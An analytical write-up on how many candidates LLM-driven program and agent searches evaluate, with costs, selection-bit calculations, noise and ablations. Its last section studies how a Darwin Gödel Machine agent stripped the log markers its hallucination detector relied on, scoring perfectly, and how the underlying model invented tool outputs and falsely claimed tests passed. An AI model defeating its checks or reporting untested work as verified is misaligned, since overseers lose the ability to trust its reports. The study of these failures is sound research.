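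This breakdown is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the DGM, one without self-improvement and one without an archive, for about $10,000 each. In both, 32.5% of the new agents could edit code. If each version produced 80 agents, 26 worked and 54 did not, and the same calculation gives $12,250 for testing alone, which is more than the whole run cost. Broken agents probably cost less per task than working ones, since an agent that cannot edit files may stop early. The figure of 2,850 tests doesn't depend on these prices.

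Testing the same number of candidates cost 70 times as much on SWE-bench as on Polyglot, the other benchmark. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost about $5, partly because a cheaper model, OpenAI's o3-mini, attempted them. Testing all 80 agents would have cost at most about $400, though the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, and the best agents solved 40.7% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

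Wang and colleagues measure HGM's budget in single tests, each one agent's attempt at one task. In their main comparison, they gave every system 800 tests, less than a third of the number in the original DGM run. That is enough to test only 13 agents on all 60 tasks. HGM's narrow win over the DGM on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare at the DGM's original budget.

HGM also used its hardware more efficiently because it tests and modifies many agents at the same time. Its 800 tests took 517 hours of allocated processor time on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM. On Polyglot, HGM took 347 hours and the DGM took 2,385.

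In a larger run, Wang and colleagues gave HGM 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, ten times as many tests as in the earlier run. HGM's rule for creating agents allows about 220 agents after 8,000 tests, only about four times as many as in the earlier run, so each agent attempted 36 tasks on average. The final agent solved 61.4% of the tasks, up from 53.2% for the initial agent.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 100-round run on paper review and robot rewards used 83.6 million tokens, 33 million to modify agents and 50.6 million to test them. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that every agent took the full set of tests, while agents that failed an early stage took fewer. The main comparison covered five methods with five runs each, which produced 2,500 new agents.

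Token counts also leave out a large part of the computation in these runs. Each agent writes up to six reward functions for a simulated robot, which takes only about 6,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 for reviewing 100 papers. But each reward function is then used to train a robot by reinforcement learning, an inner search over ways of walking that uses no tokens.

### Short runs, repeated many times

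Other recent searches have also evaluated few candidates. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system that beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after only 150 candidates. The paper's other experiments used fewer candidates and did more work on each.

In one experiment, ShinkaEvolve designed agents to answer questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each of 75 candidate agents attempted 30 questions three times and could call a language model up to ten times per attempt. The search therefore involved 6,750 attempts and up to 67,500 model calls.

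In another experiment, each candidate was a formula for balancing the work among parts of a language model. To score it, Lange and colleagues trained a model with 556 million parameters on over two billion tokens of text. This took so much compute that they stopped after 30 candidates, which together required more than 60 billion tokens of training.

Single runs in 2026 have often stayed in the same range. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) evaluates 90 new candidates per run and compares its system with OpenEvolve runs of up to 180 candidates. Each ShinkaEvolve run in *ExpEvolve* (2026) generates 199 programs.

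Researchers have used larger budgets to repeat runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* analyses 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 for each combination of five tasks and three systems. The runs produced 120,000 proposals and used about 2.9 billion tokens. The number of proposals is still only 6% of the number of programs in one FunSearch experiment.

The table gives the number of new candidates in a single run. The averages for HGM follow from its rule for creating agents.

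| System and task | New candidates | Testing per candidate | Cost, time or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, admissible set | About 2,000,000 | About 14 seconds | $800–1,400; 250–500 kWh; two days |
| AlphaEvolve, mathematical problems | Thousands | A timed search, such as 100 seconds | A few dollars for model calls across many runs on one easy problem |
| ADAS, agents for reasoning questions | Dozens | A set of questions, with up to five revisions after errors | About $300 |
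| DGM, SWE-bench | 80 | 10, 60 or 200 tasks | About $22,000; two weeks |
| DGM, Polyglot | 80 | 10 or 60 tasks | At most about $400 for testing |
| HGM, 60 SWE-bench tasks | About 55 | About 15 tasks on average | 517 processor-hours |
| HGM, 500 SWE-bench tasks | About 220 | About 36 tasks on average | 8,000 tests |
| Hyperagents, papers and robots | 100 | Up to 100 papers and 6 robot trainings | About 83.6 million tokens |
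| ShinkaEvolve, examination questions | 75 | 90 attempts at questions | Up to 67,500 model calls |
| ShinkaEvolve, model training | 30 | Training one model | Over 60 billion training tokens |
| OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve | 200 | One scoring | 2.7–7.7 million tokens |

### What a candidate count leaves out

Some programs never reach the evaluator, so the proposer writes more programs than are scored. ShinkaEvolve can reject a new program that closely resembles an earlier one, and EvoAlloc discards some programs without a full evaluation. AgenticEvolve counts every call to the evaluator, including calls that fail or time out, but it doesn't count any experiments that its agents design and run without calling the evaluator.

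Rounds, like candidates, vary between methods. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) gives ADAS 20 rounds and another method, KDLoop, 10. It treats these budgets as roughly equal because KDLoop designs and runs several experiments in each round.

Counting model calls does not solve the problem either. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that requests several programs in one call and varies the number according to how well the search is going. In the 600-run comparison, a single program took between 1.3 and 1.8 calls on average, because of retries and calls that guide the search. ExpEvolve excludes from its budget the calls in which its model proposes and judges ideas.

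*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task. For the same task and number of proposals, one system used up to 1.9 times as many tokens as another. Proposals also use more tokens later in a run, because the prompt includes the program being revised and part of the archive, and both grow.

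This affects a common test of whether evolution helps, in which researchers compare an evolutionary run with the same number of programs that a model writes from the task description alone. Each of these independent programs takes only 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, so the evolutionary run uses about six times as many tokens.

With equal token budgets and programs that exploited the scoring excluded, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases and 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem. The advantage may be larger in longer runs, because the comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary data and the evolutionary scores were still rising.

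Tokens also vary in price. AgenticEvolve lists a DeepSeek model at $0.60 per million tokens of output, $0.15 for new input and $0.003 for cached input, so two runs with the same number of tokens can have very different bills. *FrugalEvo* (2026) instead tracks how the best score rises with the total cost of the language model. Even these costs may not fully match what was paid. *AgentDiscover* (2026), for example, calculates its spending from list prices, although its runs used subscriptions.

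Token counts and model costs don't include the computing power available to each candidate. In ExpEvolve's comparison, programs from its own system could use any number of processors, while those from ShinkaEvolve could use at most eight on four of the mathematical tasks. The number of programs was comparable, but ExpEvolve's programs could each run a larger search internally.

Repeating runs adds evaluations and can change which method looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, note that most papers report one run of a fixed length. They tested three systems on five tasks, varying the number and length of runs. On one task, the system that looked worst after a single run was the best after forty. On another, some of the computation used in runs of the usual length would have raised the score more if used for additional runs.

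Published counts may also omit work done before the final run. FunSearch's two million programs do not include the earlier search for a smaller set, I(12, 7), which revealed the symmetry that made the larger search feasible. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold in the DGM's staged tests after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

The same thing happens when researchers discover a hack, repair the evaluator and start again. Suppose they do this four times and publish the fifth run, and each run has 200 candidates. They have then evaluated 1,000 candidates, and the first 800 helped them find the evaluator's flaws. Auditing finished runs adds evaluations too. In the 600-run comparison, two of the five tasks had flaws that the researchers could detect only by rerunning programs. They reran about six programs from each of the 240 runs on these tasks, or roughly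 1,400 in all.

The count that matters for objective hacking depends on the flaw. Tampering requires the proposer to write code for it, so the best guide is the number of programs scored across all runs, including those the researchers abandoned. For gaps in a scoring rule, the inner evaluations also count. On noisy benchmarks, a weak agent can pass a short test by luck, so the number of tests per agent matters as much as the number of agents.

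## How much optimization does that represent?

FunSearch's two million programs outnumber the DGM's 80 agents by 25,000 to 1, but the gap in selection pressure is much narrower. Selection pressure can be measured in **selection bits**, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates that a search compares to pick one. Eighty candidates give 6.3 bits, 2,000 give 11 and two million give 21.

Each bit of selection corresponds to discarding the worse half of the candidates. Picking one candidate out of 64 therefore takes six bits, and picking one out of 128 takes seven. Going from 80 agents to 160 adds one bit, the same as going from one million programs to two million.

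Selection bits measure how rare the winner is among the programs that the proposer tends to write, but not how much better it is. If nearly all programs score the same, 21 bits of selection gain almost nothing, while 11 bits are usually enough to find a program that is far better than the rest and turns up once in a thousand.

### The best-of-n formula

Research on language models uses a closely related measure. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n independent outputs and a scoring rule picks the best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this shifts the model's behaviour. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made them. The usual formula is

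divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula can be derived by giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1). Because an ordinary output is equally likely to have any rank, this density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of getting an output of that rank. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

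| Candidates | Example | Selection bits | Best-of-n divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | One DGM run | 6.3 | 3.4 nats (4.9 bits) |
| 2,000 | A run with a few thousand programs | 11.0 | 6.6 nats (9.5 bits) |
| 2,000,000 | FunSearch, admissible set | 20.9 | 13.5 nats (19.5 bits) |
| 50,000,000 | FunSearch with random edits | 25.6 | 16.7 nats (24.1 bits) |

For large n, the divergence is about 1.4 bits lower than the selection bits, so the two measures rank budgets in the same order.

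The derivation assumes that the outputs are independent draws from one distribution and that no two different outputs have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that even under these assumptions the formula is only an upper limit. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the chance of the good output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, while the formula keeps growing with n.

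The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that duplicates are rare. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. With 2,000 candidates, that guarantees a small error only if every program has a probability far below 1 in 8 million. Long programs probably meet this condition, but a function of a few lines may not. Ties are also common, since an agent that attempts 60 tasks can get only 61 different scores.

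### Selection that builds on earlier selection

Evolutionary search breaks the assumption of independent draws, because each winner changes what the proposer writes next. Suppose a search generates 100 programs, keeps the best, generates 100 variations of it, and continues this way for 20 rounds in total. It evaluates 2,000 programs. Picking the best of 2,000 independent draws takes the same number of evaluations and gives 11 bits of optimization. But each round of the evolutionary search can add log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so 20 rounds can add up to 133 bits.

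The difference comes from feedback on partial solutions. Suppose a combination lock has 20 dials of 100 positions each, which gives 10^40 combinations, or about 2^133. A thief who can hear each dial click into place needs at most 2,000 tries. If the lock makes no sound until every dial is right, 2,000 tries will almost certainly fail.

133 bits is therefore an upper limit. A search reaches it only if every round produces a one-in-a-hundred improvement, the score reflects that improvement, and later rounds keep it. Some selection only prevents decline. If most edits damage a program, choosing the best of several may only recover the parent's quality. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 new agents could still edit code, so about one of the 6.3 bits went into rejecting broken agents.

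The size of the archive affects how well gains accumulate. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) varied it from 70 to 10,000 programs in searches with a small language model. A small archive sometimes led to faster progress during the first 20,000 or so programs, because the search returned more often to the best ones. After that, the small archive produced little further improvement, while larger archives kept enough variety for the search to continue. A search that keeps only its current best program uses each improvement immediately but can get stuck.

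### What the proposer learns from scores and logs

Selection bits also exclude the information the proposer receives in its prompt. A DGM agent's score on 60 tasks contains at most log₂ 61 = 5.9 bits, but the list of which tasks it passed can contain up to 60 bits. The pass/fail results of all the tests in the DGM's run could contain at most about 2,850 bits, one per test, which is hundreds of times as many as the choice of one winner from 80.

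The logs contain even more information. A score of 0.2 shows that an agent fails often, but a log may show that it overwrote a whole file while trying to change one part of it. The model that proposes the next change can then suggest a better editor instead of waiting for a random edit to produce one. No simple formula gives the value of this information, because most of a log is irrelevant and the proposer may misread the rest.

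Pelleriti and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the prompt contributes. They took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Breakthroughs therefore often depended less on luck than the rarity of their exact code would suggest. But the prompt contained the parent program, so a new program could score well just by preserving what the parent already did. In one case, the new programs scored roughly the same as the parent, which was still 96% of the breakthrough score.

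### Why bits do not compare across proposers

Comparing searches by bits of selection can be misleading, as FunSearch's test with random edits shows. The random editor inserted calculations at random places, deleted existing ones and swapped their inputs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tuned it so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Its runs of over 50 million programs (25.6 bits) still did worse than FunSearch's runs of about two million model-written programs (21 bits).

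Bits of selection measure how far a result is from a proposer's ordinary output, so the count depends on the proposer. Most random edits break a program or do nothing useful, while a language model has learned from a great deal of working code. A proposer that is 1,000 times as likely to write a good program needs about 10 fewer bits of selection to find one.

The choice of language model can matter just as much. In ThetaEvolve's tests without weight updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 307,200 circle-packing programs per run, and its best sum of radii in three runs was 2.25. A model with 8 billion parameters did far better, reaching 2.636 with about 33,000 programs per run, or three fewer bits of selection.

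*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar observation from a search for large grids of ones and zeros that avoid a forbidden pattern. Cheap models could write a good basic program, but the last improvements required stronger models. The researchers switched models partway through their runs and did not test the switch separately, so this is more an observation from practice than a measured effect.

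People can also do part of the optimization before the search starts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve three times on circle packing with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints about where to place large and small circles. All three runs matched the best result published for ShinkaEvolve. With few hints in the prompt, only one run in three did.

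Reformulating the problem had an even larger effect. On an inequality from mathematical analysis, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and could optimize them more easily. Every method now reached 0.3482 on the same budget. That gain was about 20 times as large, and a count of candidates does not reflect it.

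Selection bits are therefore useful for comparing runs that share a proposer, prompt, starting program and search space. A higher bit count does not necessarily mean a more optimized result when systems differ in these respects.

### Does evolution beat plain sampling?

One way to measure the effect of accumulated selection is to run the search without it. In FunSearch's no-evolution test, the researchers gave the model the same original prompt every time and kept the best result. None of the five runs completed the admissible set, and their average result was well below the full system's. The version without a skeleton also did badly.

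Other parts of FunSearch mattered less. With a single island, the search found large sets but never the complete one. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it found the complete set once in five runs, compared with twice for the full system. Five runs are too few to distinguish one success from two, but the experiments do show that building on earlier programs and using a skeleton both helped a lot on this problem.

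The DGM's ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time, held the number of candidates at 80.

| Version | What it changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | – | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

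The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. After eighty attempts, the search without an archive had gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This version generates one child at a time and keeps it if it works, whatever its score, so it selects for the ability to edit code and hardly at all for performance.

The other differences are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where results varied by a few points. The gaps of 8 to 11 points between the full system and the greedy and fixed-agent versions are probably too large to result from that variation alone, but one run of each alternative is not enough to establish how much each component contributes.

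Newer comparisons are less favourable to evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested two very simple methods. Independent sampling uses a model to generate many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a few randomly chosen programs that ran without errors, and then generates another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to include in a prompt.

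Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, and independent sampling did so on four, with each method given $20 per problem. Both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling also beat a specialized search system in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. Because of the cost, ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so the individual wins and losses are less reliable than the overall pattern.

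These results agree with the token-matched comparison of 600 runs, in which evolution usually had an advantage of 5% or less. They appear to conflict with FunSearch's ablation, but the proposers and tasks differed. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their simple methods. For a problem such as circle packing, a strong recent model can often write a complete optimizer in one attempt, so there may be few improvements left for evolution to accumulate. FunSearch's older model wrote short functions, and good ones were apparently much harder to produce in one attempt.

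Results with a larger budget are mixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared independent sampling with OpenEvolve, allowing each 25,600 programs from the same model. OpenEvolve did better on two inequalities and on cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity, while independent sampling did better on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that they left too little room for many responses. Whether evolution adds much to a given number of samples depends on whether a single attempt can reach a good solution.

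### What happened inside 121 runs

Final scores cannot show how a search used its budget, so Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoTrace, a collection of 121 runs by four systems on 16 tasks. It contains 10,672 different programs and a full record of which program came from which.

The short lineages of the winning programs limit how much selection could accumulate. If N candidates are divided among the L steps of a lineage, the lineage can gain at most L × log₂(N/L) bits. For 100 candidates, that is about 24 bits with six steps, the median on mathematical problems, and 19 bits with four steps, the median on programming contests. Choosing the best of 100 candidates once gives 6.6 bits, so evolution could still add a good deal, but far less than 20 successful rounds of 100 candidates could.

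Progress was also uneven, usually with a sudden jump followed by a long period without improvement. The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems and about halfway through on contests.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition is useful, since reversing a harmful change also restores old lines. But the rising share suggests that models increasingly repeated earlier work, perhaps because the prompt includes the current program and little of its history.

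A language model labelled each edit by type. The most common type was tuning constants, such as the number of attempts or the step size. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely than other edits to raise its score, with odds about 1.55 times as high. Adding an outside software library had the highest estimated odds, at 3.58 times, but that estimate rests on 104 edits in the one category where the model's labels did not match human labels well.

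Because so many edits changed constants, Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether an ordinary tuning method could produce the same improvements. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept each program's structure fixed and gave a standard optimizer 24 evaluations to adjust its constants. Tuning improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with their run's final best, 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry run, evolution ended with a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program raised its score to 0.886.

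On these mathematical problems, the later rounds of evolution often did what a tuning method that uses little compute could have done, and did not necessarily produce more elaborate algorithms. Fifteen programs are a small sample, and the result depends on how many adjustable constants a program contains, so it may not apply to agents, whose improvements often involve new tools or procedures.

### When the winner is partly lucky

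Selection can favour luck as well as quality. If an agent solves each of n independent tasks with probability p, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 tasks and p = 0.5, that is 6.5 percentage points.

Suppose all 41 working agents in the DGM's SWE-bench run had the same true solve rate of 50%. The highest of 41 random errors is on average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring agent would score about 64%, or 14 points too high, even though the search had improved nothing. This overestimate grows with the number of agents compared and shrinks as each agent is tested on more tasks.

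The 14-point figure assumes that agents have a 50% chance of solving each task. In practice, some tasks are easy enough that nearly every agent solves them, and others are so hard that almost none do. If agents had a 90% chance of solving half the tasks and a 10% chance of solving the rest, the random error would fall to 3.9 points and the winner's excess to about 8.

Real agents also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true ability and random error both vary roughly like a bell curve, the expected genuine share of the lead is

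genuine share = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

If the two vary equally, half of the lead is luck. This is regressional Goodhart in numerical form.

The DGM's extra tests reduce the problem without removing it. A top agent attempts 140 more tasks, but its new score still includes the original 60. If luck raised the score on those 60 by 14 points, it would raise the score on all 200 by about four.

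The Polyglot results show the expected kind of drop. The DGM's best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been chosen for its score, did about equally well on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%. On the full benchmark, the best agent still solved more than twice as many tasks as the starting agent.

Tests on a different benchmark also indicate real improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the search had used no Polyglot tasks. Luck on the SWE-bench tasks cannot explain that result. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%, a much smaller gain.

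Gideoni and colleagues found a case in which noise largely determined the winner. They compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling as ways to design agents for mathematics exam questions. Each search picked its agent using three attempts at the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points, while that of simple human-designed agents fell by about five. The 2025 questions may be harder, but the searches had also picked agents whose 2024 scores were inflated.

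The winners' scores also fell when the researchers tested them ten times on the original questions. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared, as a run of ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 49% chance of beating a run of the agent from independent sampling. On the new questions, all the evolved agents did worse than simply asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

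Reducing the standard deviation of a candidate's score on the 2025 examination to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, at about 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues suggest retesting only the top candidates, such as the best 20%, which they estimate would cost half as much as giving every candidate the longer test.

They also replaced the average score with the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of an agent beats one run of each of its rivals. An agent that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise has a higher average than one that always scores 20%, but scores lower nine times out of ten. With retesting and this measure, independent sampling found an agent that performed about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. Retesting reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't catch a bad program that the evaluator consistently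 scores highly.

### How selection differs from training

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. If the only reward is pass or fail, each attempt, or training episode, provides at most one bit of information. It provides less when the outcome is predictable, averaging 0.08 bits if 1% of attempts succeed.

Searching over programs and training a model's weights get the same amount of information from each evaluation, but they differ in how much of it they keep. Choosing the best of 25,600 programs keeps 14.6 bits, while 25,600 pass-or-fail episodes could supply up to 25,600 bits to the weights. Actual training captures less, because episodes repeat one another and single updates are noisy. Evolution keeps more than a single choice does, because its archive and prompts preserve information about many candidates. But if the proposer is frozen,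 all that information has to fit into the prompt whenever the proposer needs it.

Training also takes more computation per attempt than searching with a frozen model, because the system has to calculate how to change the weights as well as run the model. When FunSearch uses StarCoder to propose programs, nearly all the energy used to produce them goes into training StarCoder before the search begins.

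Another difference is that selection with frozen weights leaves its result in code, which someone can connect to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

Such transfer is not guaranteed. With different models, the best Polyglot agent improved on the starting agent by only about one point. The search had optimized the code around o3-mini, and the stronger replacement models may have benefited less from the additions. Even when the model is frozen, the code that a search produces can depend on that model's particular weaknesses.

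### Updating the weights during the search

Some recent systems combine the two approaches. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al.) works on one problem for 50 rounds. In each round, it picks eight starting points from its archive, and the model makes 64 attempts from each, for 512 in all. It then updates a small set of weights added to the model and uses the new version in the next round. A run costs about $500 and, at the average lengths the researchers assume, uses about 490 million tokens.

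Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes average reward, but a discovery requires only one outstanding program. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the best attempts in each group. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 would be a discovery, but ordinary training would reward it only slightly more than competing programs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested four combinations of training and building on earlier programs to separate the effects of the two. All four used 25,600 attempts at the same task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor.

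| Method | Builds on earlier programs | Updates weights | Fastest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No | No | 5,352 µs |
| Training alone | No | Yes | 5,274 µs |
| Search alone | Yes | No | 2,061 µs |
| TTT-Discover | Yes | Yes | 1,203 µs |

With the same 14.6 selection bits, the slowest result took more than four times as long as the fastest. Training barely reduced the time when each attempt started from scratch, but cut it by another 42% when the search could build on earlier programs. The training goal also mattered. A version that built on earlier programs and trained for average reward took 1,986 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. These are single runs on one task, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

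ThetaEvolve combines search and training in a similar way, and its tests cover more tasks. Wang and colleagues compared trained and frozen models in seven combinations of task and model, with three runs each. The best trained run beat the best frozen run in all seven, although the frozen runs generated between 1.5 and 3 times as many programs. The trained runs also had better average results in six. The exception was a matrix problem with the smaller model, where the frozen runs did slightly better on average with three times as many programs.

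The archive was also essential here. In ThetaEvolve, a trained model that always started from the original program did worse than a frozen model that could build on its earlier work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the problems being so hard that a model is extremely unlikely to write an advanced program in one step. Building on earlier work allows smaller improvements, which can be rewarded during training.

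Training also changed how the model improves programs in general. The researchers froze the smaller model after 150 rounds of training on circle packing and used it in new searches. It made faster progress than the original model on circle packing, and its average results were also better on problems it had not trained on. Checking only the final program from such a run would therefore miss what the model learned and may carry into its next task.

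## How did the Darwin Gödel Machine bypass its hallucination check?

In one experiment, the DGM produced an agent that got a perfect score on a test for invented tool use because the agent's code no longer wrote the log markers that the test relied on. The language model inside the agent could still invent tool results, but the test could not detect them. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the case in an appendix to their paper, ran the experiment to find out whether the DGM could improve something other than coding scores.

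### Tests that never ran

To run a command, a language model sends a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The agent's software then runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that powered the agents, tended to write both the call and its result as ordinary text when the conversation was very long and contained all the earlier calls and outputs. The software did not treat that text as a request, so no command ran. Researchers call such invented output a hallucination.

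The example in the appendix comes from a Django task involving the PostgreSQL database. The model wrote that it would run the project's tests, gave a command and immediately followed it with an invented result, in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had verified, said the tests ran quickly because they only simulate the database program, and concluded that it had fixed the problem.

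Invented results stay in the conversation, where the model reads them again at later steps. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model later took its own fake log as evidence that its code changes had passed the tests. An agent misled like this may submit a solution it has never tested.

### How the detector worked

Zhang and colleagues added special markers to the agent's log wherever its software made a real tool call. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers. Only the software was supposed to write them, so a marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call.

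The Django example suggests why this could work. The model labelled its invented command and output with phrases such as "Tool Used" and "Tool Result", which match the names of the markers in the agent's code. It was apparently copying the layout of real calls from earlier in the conversation, so if that layout includes a marker, the model will probably copy the marker too.

The detector's reliance on markers is also its weakness. As the appendix describes it, the detector looks for markers, counts text without any as free of hallucination, and does not compare the model's statements with a separate list of the commands that ran. If the agent's software stops writing markers, the model has none to copy, and its fake calls pass the check.

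### Three tasks and 150 agents

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, scored between 0 and 2 on each, and received the average as its final score. On each task, an agent earned one point if the detector found no hallucination in its log, and a second if it also used tools in every call to Claude. The second point presumably kept agents from avoiding fake tool calls by hardly using tools.

Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that hallucinates on one task is likely to do so on others. That is reasonable if hallucinations are frequent, but three tasks will often miss rare ones. An agent with an independent 10% chance of hallucinating on each task would complete three tasks without hallucinating 73% of the time.

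The short test made a longer run affordable. This run lasted 150 iterations and needed about 450 attempts at tasks, which would cost about $2,600 at the published price of $350 for 60 tasks. The DGM's main SWE-bench run tested 80 agents and needed more than 2,850 attempts. The other settings were the same as in the main runs.

### Node 96, a partial fix

Zhang and colleagues number the agents as nodes in a family tree, with the starting agent as node 0. One of the two agents they single out, node 96, had the second-highest score, 1.67, and they judged that it achieved this without objective hacking.

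The changes that led to node 96 began with better logging of tool calls, which made hallucinations easier to detect. Later changes introduced several possible remedies. One deleted a fake call from the model's output when the agent's code determined that no tool had run. This can stop the agent from relying on invented results if the deletion happens before the text goes back into the conversation, though it doesn't stop the model from inventing them.

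Node 96 averaged 1.67 over three tasks, for a total of 5 points out of 6. A task with a detected hallucination earns less than one point, and the other two tasks can earn at most four together, so the detector must have found no hallucination in any of the three. Node 96 lost its point on tool use, because at least one call to Claude did not involve a tool. That may have been harmless, since the model needs no tool to sum up its work.

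The detector gave node 96 the same full marks on hallucination as node 114, the agent that bypassed it. The two agents differ in their code, but less sharply than their labels suggest. Deleting a fake call also deletes the text that the detector would have flagged. Code that deleted only the markers and left the invented result in place would be a hack, although it might look much the same.

The appendix reports no further test of node 96 on other tasks or with another detector. It also does not report whether the change helped the agent solve more programming problems. The evidence for a real improvement is what the code does and the results on three tasks.

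### Node 114, a perfect score

Node 114, which scored 2.0, was only two modifications away from the starting agent, but the search took a long time to find it. If nodes are numbered in order of creation, the DGM had already produced 113 other agents, and a run of 80 iterations would have ended before producing this one.

The edit that led to node 114 changed the function the agent uses to communicate with Claude. The old version recorded each real tool call as three entries (the tool's name, its input and its result), each labelled with a marker. The new version recorded the same information in a single entry with plain labels. It also replaced a fourth marker, which had labelled the model's response to the tool result. A comment in the new code gives the purpose as "Use structured format instead of text markers".

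The new log omits only the markers, and a programmer who didn't know about the detector might consider it tidier. But the detector relied on those markers, so it could no longer detect anything. The edit did not alter the checking function or the score, and it did not stop the model from inventing tool results.

The missing markers do not fully explain the perfect score, because node 114 also earned the second point on every task. If the scoring code had used the markers to count real tool calls, it would have found none. It must have either taken the count from somewhere else or accepted a count of zero. Zhang and colleagues do not explain which.

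Node 114 may not have passed the hack on to other agents. The DGM bars agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, so node 114 had no descendants if that rule applied here and 2.0 counted as perfect. The appendix doesn't say how the researchers adapted the selection formula, which was designed for scores between 0 and 1, to scores between 0 and 2.

### What the researchers revealed and what they hid

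Zhang and colleagues say the edit violated their instruction to the agent not to change the special markers. They paraphrase the instruction instead of printing it, so there is some doubt about how directly the edit violated it. The published edit removes the lines that write the markers to the log, but doesn't redefine the markers. If the instruction was to keep logging the markers, the edit plainly violated it. If it only ruled out changing their text, the edit followed the wording but defeated the purpose.

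The researchers also hid the checking functions from the coding agent while it modified itself, so the agent that wrote the edit had not read the detector's code. They could not hide the markers this way, because the markers were in the file the agent was editing. The instruction to leave them alone also suggested that something depended on them.

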